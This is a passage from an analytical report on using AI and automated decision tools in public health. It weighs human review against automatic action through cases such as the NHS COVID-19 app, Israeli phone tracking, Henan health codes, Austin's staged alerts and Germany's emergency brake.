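Koua's figure covers the whole system, much of which is not AI. Laboratories now enter results in a shared database so that national and regional teams see new cases the same day. Health workers record contacts on phones and tablets, and a mobile platform sorts alerts from the community. Those changes alone might have helped countries detect outbreaks sooner, so the fall to two days does not show what AI contributed.

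The WHO's African office also has an AI-enabled system, the Preparedness Data Exchange, that combines risk scores, laboratory trends, climate data and media reports. *From Data to Decisions*, the office's account republished by allAfrica, credits the system with shortening the time between a signal and a coordinated response. This is a more useful measure than detection time alone, because earlier detection saves nobody if the response starts no sooner. The WHO's usual target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to begin an early response, or 15 in all. If detection takes two days and the other steps stay the same, the response begins after ten days. If infections double every five days, the outbreak would then be half the size it would have reached after 15. But if the alert waits five extra days for somebody to investigate it, the response still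 begins after 15 days.

AI can also save time during the response. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that staff fighting Ebola can use it to produce a situation report in an hour instead of a day. How much this helps depends on when the reports are used. If the team that acts on them meets once a week, finishing a day earlier brings the decision forward by a week about one time in seven and otherwise changes nothing.

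According to *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, exploratory research shows that AI can bring together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review. The centre still wants human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The research is evidence that AI can speed up analysis, but not that it leads to a faster response.

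WHO (2026) has set a goal for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours by 2030. To tell whether AI helped them meet this goal, countries would need to record when each outbreak began, when a person or a program first detected it, and when the response started.

Little has been published about the use of AI in public health outside emergencies, either. Harrison (2026) searched for reports of how public health professionals in high-income countries had used AI in practice between January 2020 and July 2025. Only eight of 5,400 records qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about summarising research and one about forecasting demand for health services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness rigorously, and the findings were mixed. One chatbot helped its users, while another was ineffective and risked undermining trust in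 the organisation that developed it.

The review excluded outbreaks, so it does not count the tools that matter most in this section, and its search ended before the newest models appeared. Agencies may also use AI without publishing anything about it. The small number therefore reflects the available evidence more than how much agencies use AI. A health ministry choosing a tool today would still find very little from other agencies to guide it.

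### Why some advice helps more than other advice

A prediction is most useful when staff do not already know the answer. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025) followed the Rhode Island predictions over six periods. The model marked about 162 neighbourhoods as high risk in each period. About 64 of these, or 7.9% of all neighbourhoods, were marked every time, so an experienced outreach worker could probably have named roughly 40% of the marked places without the model. The model was more useful for the 18.7% of neighbourhoods that moved in and out of the high-risk group. In Flint, by contrast, the pipes were buried, so nobody could identify the lead ones by sight.

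Staff also need the time and supplies to act differently. In Raji and Liu's model, overloaded reviewers respond less as the number of high-risk flags grows, which fits both the sepsis alerts and the overworked teams in Rhode Island. An agency that buys a better model without adding staff may receive more warnings without acting more often.

Decision support improves outcomes only if the action it prompts also works. If a model correctly identifies a patient as high-risk, vaccinating them early has a good chance of saving their life, but advising them to stay at home may do little if they have to visit a hospital every week. A fairly crude model that leads to an effective treatment can therefore save more lives than an excellent model that leads to a weak measure.

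Whether people notice that the advice has stopped helping depends on how quickly they get feedback. Flint's crews knew the result of each dig at once, and Michigan's committee could see alerts accumulating within weeks. But Rhode Island's outreach workers could visit the right neighbourhood for six months and never learn whether they had prevented a death.

None of these cases compares an official who approves each action with a system that acts alone. We can learn from them when advice is worth having, but not whether an official's approval improves it. Experiments such as those Vaccaro and colleagues pooled compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, but they measure performance on tasks rather than population health.

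### A trial that could settle the matter

Researchers could answer both questions by randomly assigning health districts to three arrangements before the next epidemic begins. In the first, officials would work with the usual surveillance data. In the second, they would also receive forecasts and recommended actions, such as sending staff and oxygen to a particular hospital, and each action would need their approval. In the third, the system would order the same actions itself while an official watched and could stop it. Every district would need the same supplies, because differences in supplies could also affect outcomes.

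The main outcome should be deaths or severe illness. The researchers should also log each forecast, each decision and the time of each action. If deaths did not fall, they could use the log to tell whether the forecasts were wrong, officials ignored them, help arrived late or the help did not work. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the plan for a trial in American primary care, similarly separates the effect of a flag on a patient's record from the effect of the flag plus prompts towards safer prescribing. Its researchers expect results by mid-2027.

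Rhode Island's experience suggests keeping the teams separate, so that nobody works in districts with different arrangements. Raji and Liu also point to designs that randomise at two levels, first the share of cases in each district that gets the advice, then which cases get it. Researchers could then compare districts with different shares to see whether people rely on the advice more once it becomes routine, and whether helping some patients takes resources from others.

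The trial would need more districts to detect a smaller benefit. Suppose 2% of patients normally die, each district has 1,000 patients, and patients in the same district are similar enough to double the number of patients needed. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate to 1.5% would require about 22 districts in each arm. The same chance of detecting a fall to 1.8% would require nearly 150.

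A national trial could therefore detect a large benefit from forecasts, but might miss the smaller difference between approving an action and letting the system take it. Researchers can study approval more easily in frequent decisions with quick results. At the airport described earlier, they could toss a coin each morning to decide whether an official may change the testing list before it goes to the staff. After a few months they would know whether her changes found more infections or fewer, and how many minutes they took. The result would apply to little besides testing lists, but agencies could repeat the experiment for supply deliveries, calls to contacts and other daily decisions.

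## When does waiting for human review cost more than a wrong automatic decision?

Waiting for human review is worse than acting automatically when the delay does more harm than the wrong actions a reviewer would have stopped. Spending a few minutes checking a testing list does little harm if the next flight lands hours later, but a two-day review can do a great deal because infections multiply before the recommendation is approved.

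Suppose software recommends closing a market linked to 100 infections. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, H the harm of closing the market needlessly, D the harm of delay when closure is right, and q the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches. Then

expected harm of acting at once = pH,

expected harm of reviewing first = (1 − p)D + p(1 − q)H.

Acting at once is better when

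(1 − p)D > qpH.

The left side is the average cost of the delay, and the right side is the average harm that review prevents.

With a doubling time of five days, 100 infections become about 132 during a two-day review, so D is 32 if closure would have stopped the growth. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the delay causes an average of 28.8 extra infections. If a needless closure does as much harm as 400 infections (H = 400), review prevents harm equivalent to only 20 infections, so the software should act without waiting. If H is 1,000, review prevents harm equivalent to 50 infections, so the official should check first. The table shows how large H must be for review to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

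| Time review takes | Infections double every 5 days | Infections double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 10 |
| 1 day | 270 | 130 |
| 2 days | 580 | 270 |
| 7 days | 2,950 | 1,120 |

It is therefore worth waiting for an on-call official who decides within two hours, unless a needless closure does very little harm. Much of the case for automation depends on human review being slow, and an agency can also address that by reviewing faster.

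The result also depends heavily on p. If the software is wrong 30% of the time and H is 400, the delay causes 22.4 infections but review prevents harm equivalent to 60. An agency that has not validated its software doesn't know whether p is 0.1 or 0.3, so it can't be sure whether review would prevent more harm than the delay causes.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation. If she rejects 4% of them, and each rejected closure would have prevented 300 infections, the average number of infections resulting from review rises from 28.8 to about 38.

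### What the calculation leaves out

Like w in the simulated lockdowns, H is a value judgement that no dataset contains. It is also an average, so it does not distinguish a trader with savings from one who would lose her stall.

A needless closure can also make people less willing to obey the next order, so its harm may continue after the market reopens.

If the software recommends closing 200 markets and its errors are independent, about 20 closures will be wrong. If the errors all come from one shared fault, there could instead be a 10% chance that all 200 are wrong. The expected number of wrong closures is the same, but a city can cope with losing 20 markets far more easily than 200. A reviewer who spots the fault in the first few cases can stop the rest. Because q is calculated case by case, it doesn't include this benefit.

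### The cost of a week in March 2020

Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said the evidence suggested that locking down a week before 23 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Her *Module 2 Report* on the government's decisions, published in November 2025, described the response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as "a lost month".

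Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled the effect of lockdown timing in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a simulated epidemic to data on deaths, tests, hospital patients and antibodies, then changed the date of the lockdown. In the simulation, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths by 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), so it could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800.

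In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, objected to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" the figure. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also points out that the modellers had changed the dates of both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March, so the 23,000 deaths are not the effect of the lockdown date alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was "too definitive" but stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which rested on all the evidence.

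*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a second model that also moved both sets of measures a week earlier. It estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. In both models, the delay did great harm. Both estimates, however, depend on people responding just as strongly a week earlier, when there had been fewer deaths to frighten them.

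Neither estimate covers the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

Suppose a week's delay to a needed lockdown causes 23,000 deaths (D), the recommendation to lock down has a 10% chance of being wrong (p), and review has a 50% chance of catching the error (q). A week of review is then worthwhile only if a needless lockdown is as bad as 414,000 deaths. If the recommendation is as likely to be wrong as right, the threshold falls to 46,000 deaths. These figures strongly favour a quick decision, but they are a weaker argument for an automatic one because ministers could have reviewed a recommendation in a day.

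### Was the delay in the analysis or in the decision?

AI can shorten the time between data and advice, but not the time between advice and action while politicians still make the decision. Its value in March 2020 would therefore have depended on how much of the delay came before the advice.

Some of the delay came before anyone had good advice to give. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing and poor surveillance hid the spread of the virus, and it became clear only by 13 March that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated. Better software might have brought that date forward by combining hospital reports, deaths and travel data, but it could not have replaced the missing test results.

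The early advice was also flawed. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's finding that government scientists underestimated how fast Covid was spreading and at first advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. A faster route from scientists to ministers would have delivered this wrong advice sooner.

Other delays were political. *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a graph on a Downing Street whiteboard in mid-March suggesting that without restrictions more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. The government announced voluntary measures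 on 16 March and the lockdown on 23 March, ten days after the true scale of the epidemic became clear.

Autumn 2020 is a better test case because testing had expanded and data were much better by then. Hallett found that the UK government still failed to impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, and England's second national lockdown began on 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, but their two-week lockdown began 18 days later, on 23 October. Infections would have grown 2.4-fold in that time even if they doubled only every 14 days, and faster analysis would have done little to prevent this.

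Elected governments can act quickly, however. The Scottish government introduced strict local measures early that autumn, and the Inquiry credits them with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown.

Poor preparation also took up time, because none of the four UK governments had planned for a lockdown before they needed one. They had to design it while deciding whether to use it. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, advises governments to work out possible interventions in advance. If ministers had also agreed on a trigger rule beforehand, they could have shortened the political delay without letting software choose the policy.

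### Three systems that did not wait

No health service could have reviewed every contact of every infected person at the height of the pandemic, although ministers can review a single decision such as a lockdown. Britain, Israel and China each used software to identify people at risk and then alerted or restricted them without an official checking each case.

| | NHS COVID-19 app, England and Wales | Phone tracking, Israel | Health codes, China |
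|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Alert users who spent 15 minutes within two metres of an infected user, allowing for how infectious that user probably was | Order quarantine for people located within two metres of a patient for 15 minutes | Give a red code to infected people and their close contacts |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, both the tracking and the quarantine | In practice, because the code controlled access to public places |
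| Evidence | About 1 million cases averted in a year, according to a model | 3.5% to 4.6% of located contacts tested positive | 1,317 deliberately false red codes in one city; the benefit is hard to separate from that of mass testing and lockdowns |
| Appeal | None against an alert, but users could ignore it | None at first, later through the Health Ministry | A city telephone hotline, in the Henan case |

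### How accurate were the alerts?

The British and Israeli rules were nearly the same, but the systems measured distance differently. The NHS app used Bluetooth signals between phones, as *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* explains. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, used phone location data that it normally collected to track militants. Privacy International's *Israel* notes that such data could not distinguish two people in the same room from a resident and a food courier on either side of a door. The data was therefore too imprecise for the Israeli rule.

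The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts by early August 2020, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5%, tested positive. Among contacts that investigators identified by interviewing patients, about 24% tested positive.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because patients tend to name their relatives, who are more likely than strangers to catch the virus. After adjusting for relatives and duplicate contacts, the Health Ministry put the share for phone tracking at 7.3% in its second period of use. Tracking also found people whom interviews would have missed. Nearly 30% of the patients whose details the ministry passed to the Shin Bet were among the contacts that tracking had located.

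The NHS app looks only slightly better on the same measure. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that 5% to 7% of the people it alerted in late 2020 later entered a positive test. The true share who were infected was higher, because contacts without symptoms couldn't get a free laboratory test until the following spring.

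An uninfected contact may still have sat beside a patient for an hour, so alerting her was not necessarily an error. A reviewer who telephones her can discover that she was at home that day, but only a test can show whether she caught the virus. In the calculation, q may be high for location errors and close to zero for everyone else, so testing contacts would often do more good than reviewing their cases. In August 2021 the app began advising some users, mainly vaccinated ones, to take a test instead of isolating.

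The evidence that the app reduced infections is fairly strong. Kendall and colleagues summarise a study of its first three months by Wymant and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2021. The study estimated that the app reduced cases by 13% when it modelled how many infections the alerts prevented, and by 24% when it compared areas with different levels of use. A later change to the app supports both estimates, although it was not planned as an experiment. On 29 October 2020 the developers changed the settings so that each infected user triggered 2.9 times as many alerts, and the estimated effect on infections grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

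Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first full year. Their estimate of deaths prevented ranges from 4,600 to 13,000 depending on their assumptions, including how far people reduced risky contact after an alert. The app sent about 7 million alerts, or roughly seven for each case prevented and 730 for each death prevented.

Human approval of each alert would have reduced the app's benefit. Alerts usually arrived within four hours of a positive result reaching the app, and the system could handle any number of cases. Human tracers reached fewer contacts per patient when cases were high, which is when delay does the most harm.

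### Freedom to ignore an alert

People identified by the two systems tested positive at similar rates, so accuracy alone does not explain why the app was easier to tolerate. A larger difference is that nobody had to install the app, and its alerts, unlike calls from human contact tracers, created no legal duty to isolate. A user who knew the infected person had been on the other side of a wall could ignore the alert and stay at work.

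The choice to use the app was not entirely free, because in the spring of 2021 visitors to some venues had to leave their details, and scanning a code with the app was the easiest way to do it. A wrong alert could also harm someone who followed it. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes users who isolated for ten days because of incorrect results, which hurt their income and well-being.

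When alerts surged in June and July 2021, newspapers called it a "pingdemic". Phones with contact tracing switched on fell from a peak of 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues think the bad publicity may have contributed, but they cannot be sure. The app could record a contact only if both people were using it. If users and non-users mixed at random, 24% fewer phones would therefore mean about 42% fewer recorded contacts, and the formula does not count this harm from lost trust.

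Israel's experience shows why a government might prefer compulsion. Its Health Ministry also had a voluntary tracing app, but about 900,000 people used it in a country with 5.6 million smartphones. In one summer week, more people removed the app than downloaded it. The ministry had few human contact tracers, so it turned to the Shin Bet, whose leaders were reluctant, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021).

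Each error did more harm because people had to obey a quarantine order even when they knew it was wrong. If each of the 481,858 located contacts who did not test positive had lost ten days, Israelis would have spent 272 days in quarantine for each infection found. Assuming ten days each, this is an upper limit on the waste, because many were genuine contacts and some will have been infected without taking a test.

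The courts limited the programme, but slowly. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ordered it to stop until parliament passed a law (Al-Monitor, *Israeli court stops government anti-coronavirus phone spying*, 2020). Parliament did so, and tracking resumed in full that July. In March 2021, according to Israel National News, most of the judges ruled that the state could track only people who refused to cooperate with investigators. The government brought tracking back for the Omicron variant that November, and rights groups went to court again (Saban, *Israeli rights groups petition Supreme Court over Omicron phone tracking*, 2021).

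### False red codes in Henan

The worst misuse of the Chinese codes began with people rather than a software error. In 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and some travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that several had green codes until they scanned in at the main railway station. Their codes then turned red, and they could no longer move about freely.

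Sixth Tone reports that 1,317 depositors had false red codes. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that two senior officials in the city's pandemic command made the decision and instructed three others to carry it out. The city punished all five. Within about three weeks, however, some depositors' codes had turned red again, according to Feng's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022).

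Requiring an official to approve each red code would not have protected the depositors, since officials had ordered the false ones. A record of every manual change, open to inspectors from outside the city's pandemic command, would have been more useful. So would a code that controlled access to fewer places, because one that controls access to trains, shops and offices gives whoever can change it power over much of a person's life, whether or not that person is infected.

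The NHS app's anonymous design made this kind of abuse much harder, because officials had no list of named users to target. But it also left Kendall and colleagues with only minimal, aggregated data, so they had to estimate how many alerted people were infected and how many followed the advice. A health service that wants to know exactly how well its alerts work has to collect some of the information that makes misuse possible.

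### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

An agency can put an order into effect at once and review it afterward if someone appeals.

Israel's appeal process worked poorly. Privacy International reports that thousands of people who received early quarantine orders had no right of appeal. When tracking resumed in July 2020, the Health Ministry sent more than 30,000 messages over one weekend, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020). One man who later sued said he had been asleep at home when the supposed contact occurred, and another plaintiff lived in London. Shindman's *Israel’s corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine* reports that so many people called the ministry that its phone system crashed. A ministry representative told a parliamentary committee that the tracking system had wrongly quarantined more than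 12,000 people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*.

A five-minute call to each of the 30,000 people would have taken 2,500 hours, or two eight-hour days for about 156 staff. Finding that many staff at short notice would have been hard but possible for a government that was confining tens of thousands of people to their homes. It could have made the calls after issuing the orders, so that infected contacts stayed at home in the meantime.

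Appeals can also expose faults that affect other people. The State Comptroller told the Shin Bet to use appeals to find out whether its tools were making systematic mistakes. All Israel News reports that a woman's repeated appeals led to the arrest of a Health Ministry contractor, whom police suspected of sending her false quarantine orders after their relationship ended. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many depositors said their codes turned green as soon as they called Zhengzhou's hotline. This fixed the codes quickly, but nobody had to explain why they had turned red.

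A good appeal system can make it better to act before review. Suppose the market closure would last ten days and a needless one is as bad as 1,000 infections, so that review beforehand is better. If traders can get half of the wrong closures lifted after one day, and the harm is proportional to the days lost, the harm of a needless closure (H) falls to 550. Acting at once is then slightly better, because the delay would cause 28.8 infections and review would prevent harm equivalent to 27.5. If the phone line crashes and nobody can appeal, H is 1,000 again and the city should have waited.

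## How to divide the work between models and officials

Appeals can lift some wrong orders, but an agency can prevent many more by deciding in advance what software may do by itself. The table sorts five decisions into four arrangements. Under automatic action, nobody watches individual choices, and staff check the results later. Action under supervision puts a human on the loop. A recommendation takes effect only if an official approves it. "Information only" means the software provides forecasts without suggesting a particular choice.

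| Decision | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating tests | Automatic action | There are thousands of choices a day, a needless test does little harm, and results expose errors within two days |
| Outbreak alerts | Action under supervision | Waiting for approval delays the investigation, but an epidemiologist on duty can withdraw a false alert |
| Bed planning | Recommendation | Managers have days to decide and know about staff shortages that the data omit |
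| Quarantine orders | Recommendation | Each order restricts someone's liberty, and an officer can learn facts missing from the data |
| Lockdowns | Information only | Nobody can validate the system beforehand, and the choice depends on how people value lives, schooling and income |

Eva's designers and the Greek government drew a similar line between testing travellers and restricting whole countries. The arrangement for alerts is a compromise because alerts can come late or end early. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* reports that WHO's COVID-19 alerts came before the peak in hospital patients in most of the cases it checked. But Luxembourg joined the watchlist only when its hospital numbers had nearly peaked, and the alert levels for Cyprus and Finland fell while hospital numbers there were still rising. Staff therefore need to monitor hospital numbers even when alert levels are low.

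### Checks before the system acts

In silent running, a system works on live data and records what it would have done, but nobody acts on its output. This catches models that do well on old, corrected data but fail on late, incomplete live reports. To check quarantine software, staff could test a random sample of contacts and compare the results with the software's choices. If 3.5% are infected, as among the contacts Israel's phone tracking located, staff would need to test about 2,900 contacts to find 100 infections. At 200 a day, that takes about two weeks. Officers should not see the output during that time, or their decisions will no longer be an independent comparison. Silent running cannot show how staff will respond to the advice once they see it.

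Deferral passes the cases a system is unsure of to a person, which helps with unusual cases that the training data did not cover. Let u be the chance that the system's choice is wrong and r the cost of a review, including the delay. H and q are again the harm of a mistake and the share of mistakes a reviewer catches. Passing the case on is worthwhile when

u > r / (q × H).

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes of staff time and catches half the mistakes. If a needless invitation to take a test is as bad as losing the time for 10 reviews, the threshold for review is a 20% chance of error. If closing the case of an infected contact is as bad as losing the time for 400 reviews, the threshold is 0.5%. The system could then send most invitations by itself, but could close a case only when the estimated chance of infection was 0.5% or less.

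The threshold also determines the workload. If the system passes on 300 contacts a day, reviewing them takes 100 hours, or more than 12 officers working full days. If contacts double, the agency needs 25 officers, so it must decide beforehand what to do for contacts whose cases officers don't have time to review, such as offering them a test. Deferral also fails if the system assigns high confidence to wrong estimates. If it closes the cases of 2,000 contacts at an estimated risk of 0.5%, about ten of them should be infected. If 40 are infected, the system has been closing cases it should have passed on.

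Uncertainty ranges help managers avoid relying on a single estimate. If leaving a patient without a bed is nine times as bad as leaving a bed empty, managers should plan for the forecast's 90th percentile, which gives them a 90% chance of having enough beds. If the central estimate is 500 patients and the 90th percentile is 620, they should provide 620 beds. The ranges may be too narrow in a new wave, and even adaptive conformal prediction widens them only after admissions have fallen outside them.

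### Limits while the system is acting

A cap on the number of actions the system can take limits the damage from a repeated error. A single fault could wrongly close 200 markets at once, but with a cap of 20 closures a day, it could close only 20 before the next morning's review. In a fast epidemic, the cap might also delay needed closures, so the system should call in an official who can raise the cap when it is reached.

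Automatic expiry ends a measure, or the system's permission to act, on a fixed date unless an official renews it. Without automatic expiry, restrictions can continue because nobody has the job of lifting them. A quarantine order might end after ten days and a testing system's permission after a month. Officials need a reminder a few days before the date so they don't let a necessary measure lapse by accident.

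A stop rule suspends automatic action when performance falls below a set standard. For example, an agency might suspend a model when at least four of the last ten outcomes fall outside its 90% ranges. If the errors are independent, an accurate model has only a 1.3% chance of failing any one check, while a model whose ranges contain just 60% of outcomes has a 62% chance. But ten weekly forecasts take more than two months to score, so the agency also needs rules based on events it can see immediately, such as a laboratory that stops reporting or a new variant that exceeds a set share of samples. Campbell recommends automated warnings when performance declines, a way for staff to report suspected harm, and criteria for retiring a model.

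Officials will hesitate to stop a system if the work cannot continue without it, so they need a fallback. Border staff could select travellers for testing at random. At the airport described earlier, this would find 1.7 infected travellers a day instead of about five, so officials would know that suspending the system for a day means missing about three more. For beds, managers could assume that next week's admissions will equal this week's. Kraemer and colleagues report that simple models that run offline may be more useful in an emergency than sophisticated ones that depend on good connections. Bastani and colleagues explain that Eva calculated each day's allocations in the morning because remote ports lacked reliable internet. Staff should also practise switching to the fallback.

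### Deciding beforehand with trigger rules

Officials can agree in advance on a trigger rule, which starts or ends a specific measure automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. This can shorten political delays like the one in Wales in October 2020. It also lets the public see how close a restriction is to taking effect.

Officials who rely on a trigger give up some discretion, which Greek officials chose to keep for their travel rules. A trigger can also become outdated like any other model, so somebody has to maintain it.

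### Austin's staged alerts

Austin, Texas, introduced a trigger system in May 2020 for a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists, hospitals and elected officials built it. They chose new hospital admissions as the indicator because case counts depended on how many tests were available and deaths came weeks after infection.

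In the version of the staged system analysed for October 2020 onwards, the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 admissions determined the stage. The yellow stage began above 10 admissions, orange above 20 and red above 120. Each stage had to last at least 14 days, which prevented rapid switching.

The researchers searched for thresholds that would minimize the socioeconomic cost while giving at least a 95% chance that intensive care patients would fit into 331 beds. They counted a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below. This factor is a value judgement, like w in the simulated lockdowns, and a different factor could lead to different thresholds. The table compares these thresholds with other rules in year-long simulations of Austin.

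| Rule | Median days in the red stage | Chance of too few intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Only yellow and red stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages designed around all hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| France's rule, based on the share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard's rule, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did worse than Austin's on both counts because it took effect only once intensive care beds were filling. The figures come from the designers' simulator, but the designers tested the rules on 300 scenarios they had not used to set the thresholds.

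In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated the rule and lowered the triggers for the orange and red stages. The city entered the red stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. With the old trigger, the red stage would probably have started later and the beds might have run out.

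City leaders did not announce the lower triggers until admissions were rising, because they feared that an immediate change would undermine public trust. The delay may have avoided confusion, but until the announcement people could not see the thresholds that would actually apply to them.

A trigger rule can guarantee a measure only if the body that adopts the rule has the power to impose that measure. Austin could revise its own rule, but the state could overrule the city. On 29 December, the mayor and the head of the county government ordered restaurants to serve only takeaway food between 10:30 p.m. and 6 a.m. over the New Year holiday. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports that state lawyers challenged the orders because the governor had barred local officials from setting stricter rules than his own. A district judge and an appeals court sided with the city, but the Supreme Court of Texas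 then halted enforcement (*Orders Pronounced January 1, 2021*, 2021). The model's red stage included an order to shelter in place, yet Austin could not close dining rooms at night for one long weekend.

By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas and 120 in Houston's county. Yang and colleagues, who include Austin's mayor at the time, say the system helped to reduce illness and deaths. But they did not adjust the comparison for differences between the counties, and state measures overlapped with local ones. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* notes that Austin required masks on 15 June 2020, while Texas closed bars on 26 June and required masks statewide on 3 July.

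Admissions can also trigger a measure for the wrong reason. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study of Austin's triggers, warns that an outbreak in a group with many contacts, such as nursing home residents or construction workers, could cause an unnecessary lockdown. A named official could be able to pause the trigger for 48 hours and publish the reason. A longer pause would bring back the delay that the rule was meant to prevent.

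### Germany's emergency brake

Germany wrote its trigger for restrictions into federal law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) describes the "emergency brake" that applied from 23 April 2021. If a city or district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 people on three consecutive days, restrictions began on the second day after that. They included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and a limit on private gatherings of one household plus one other person. Schools closed at a separate threshold of 165, according to the German broadcaster DW. The curfew and contact restrictions ended on the second day after five consecutive working days below 100.

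The three-day condition prevented one unusual report from closing a district, but it also delayed restrictions. If infections doubled every ten days, they would grow by about a third between the first day above the threshold and the start of restrictions.

The law applied automatically, so no local official had to issue an order. People could still go out for work, medical emergencies and similarly important reasons. Changing the rule for everyone required a federal decision. On 8 May, the government exempted vaccinated and recovered people from several restrictions with the consent of both houses of parliament. The scheme expired on 30 June.

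The court upheld the curfews and contact restrictions that November. It found them proportionate partly because they were temporary and applied only where infections were high. Automatic expiry and a local trigger therefore limited the measures' harm and also helped them survive a legal challenge.

It is less clear how much the brake reduced infections. Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021) compared infections across the German states before and after it began in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*. Infections fell steeply after it began, and more uniformly than before. The fall was also clear among people aged 15 to 59, for whom vaccination had made little difference by then. But growth had started to slow about three weeks before the brake. Hamburg, which had introduced its own curfew and contact restrictions at about that time, saw no significant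 further change once the brake began. This fits the researchers' view that such restrictions work, but Hamburg is only one state. Infections will also often fall after a rule that starts when they are high, whether or not the rule caused the fall.

Other German evaluations had similar trouble. *StopptCOVID Studie Daten Analyse und Ergebnisse* could assess some measures only in combination, because governments had tightened and relaxed them at nearly the same times. An expert commission also complained that data were inadequate and measures had been bundled together, according to Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association. Researchers could learn more by comparing districts just above and just below the threshold, as with the QCovid cut-off, if the agency keeps records of both.

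### What health department staff asked for

Local staff have also asked for thresholds tied to specific actions. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three county health departments in Pennsylvania a prototype map that used prescription records to estimate the risk of fatal overdoses in each area.

The officials doubted that they could act on a score alone. One wanted each threshold to include an action for partner organisations to take. Others wanted to compare an area with its own past or with the rest of the county, because a statewide average was of little use in a county where risk was high everywhere. They also asked for neighbourhood boundaries and local information from police and emergency services. As one official said, "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago." Illegal drugs now caused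 more of the deaths, so the prescription data missed many of the people the officials most wanted to help.

The explanations also confused officials. The prototype listed the factors that contributed most to each score, but one official saw the biggest factor improve while the score stayed the same. This can happen when other factors also change. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend designing explanations for stability, so that changes in the explanation match changes in the score. If a district's score falls from 12.2 to 11.8, the map might show that fewer high-dose prescriptions lowered it by 0.6 and more cash payments raised it by 0.2. Designers should not smooth explanations so much that they hide a real change in the epidemic.

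In the study, a few officials in one state gave their opinions of a prototype in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. The study did not test whether these changes would improve their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn that staff may come to mistrust a system if managers use rigid rules to make them follow it.

### Preparing the system and the staff

Campbell, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Outbreak Response Innovation, arranges the work in six phases:

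1. Define the decision, who will use the output and what a mistake would cost.
2. Develop and validate the model, including for different groups and places.
3. Fit it into existing work, train the users, run drills and agree how officials can override it.
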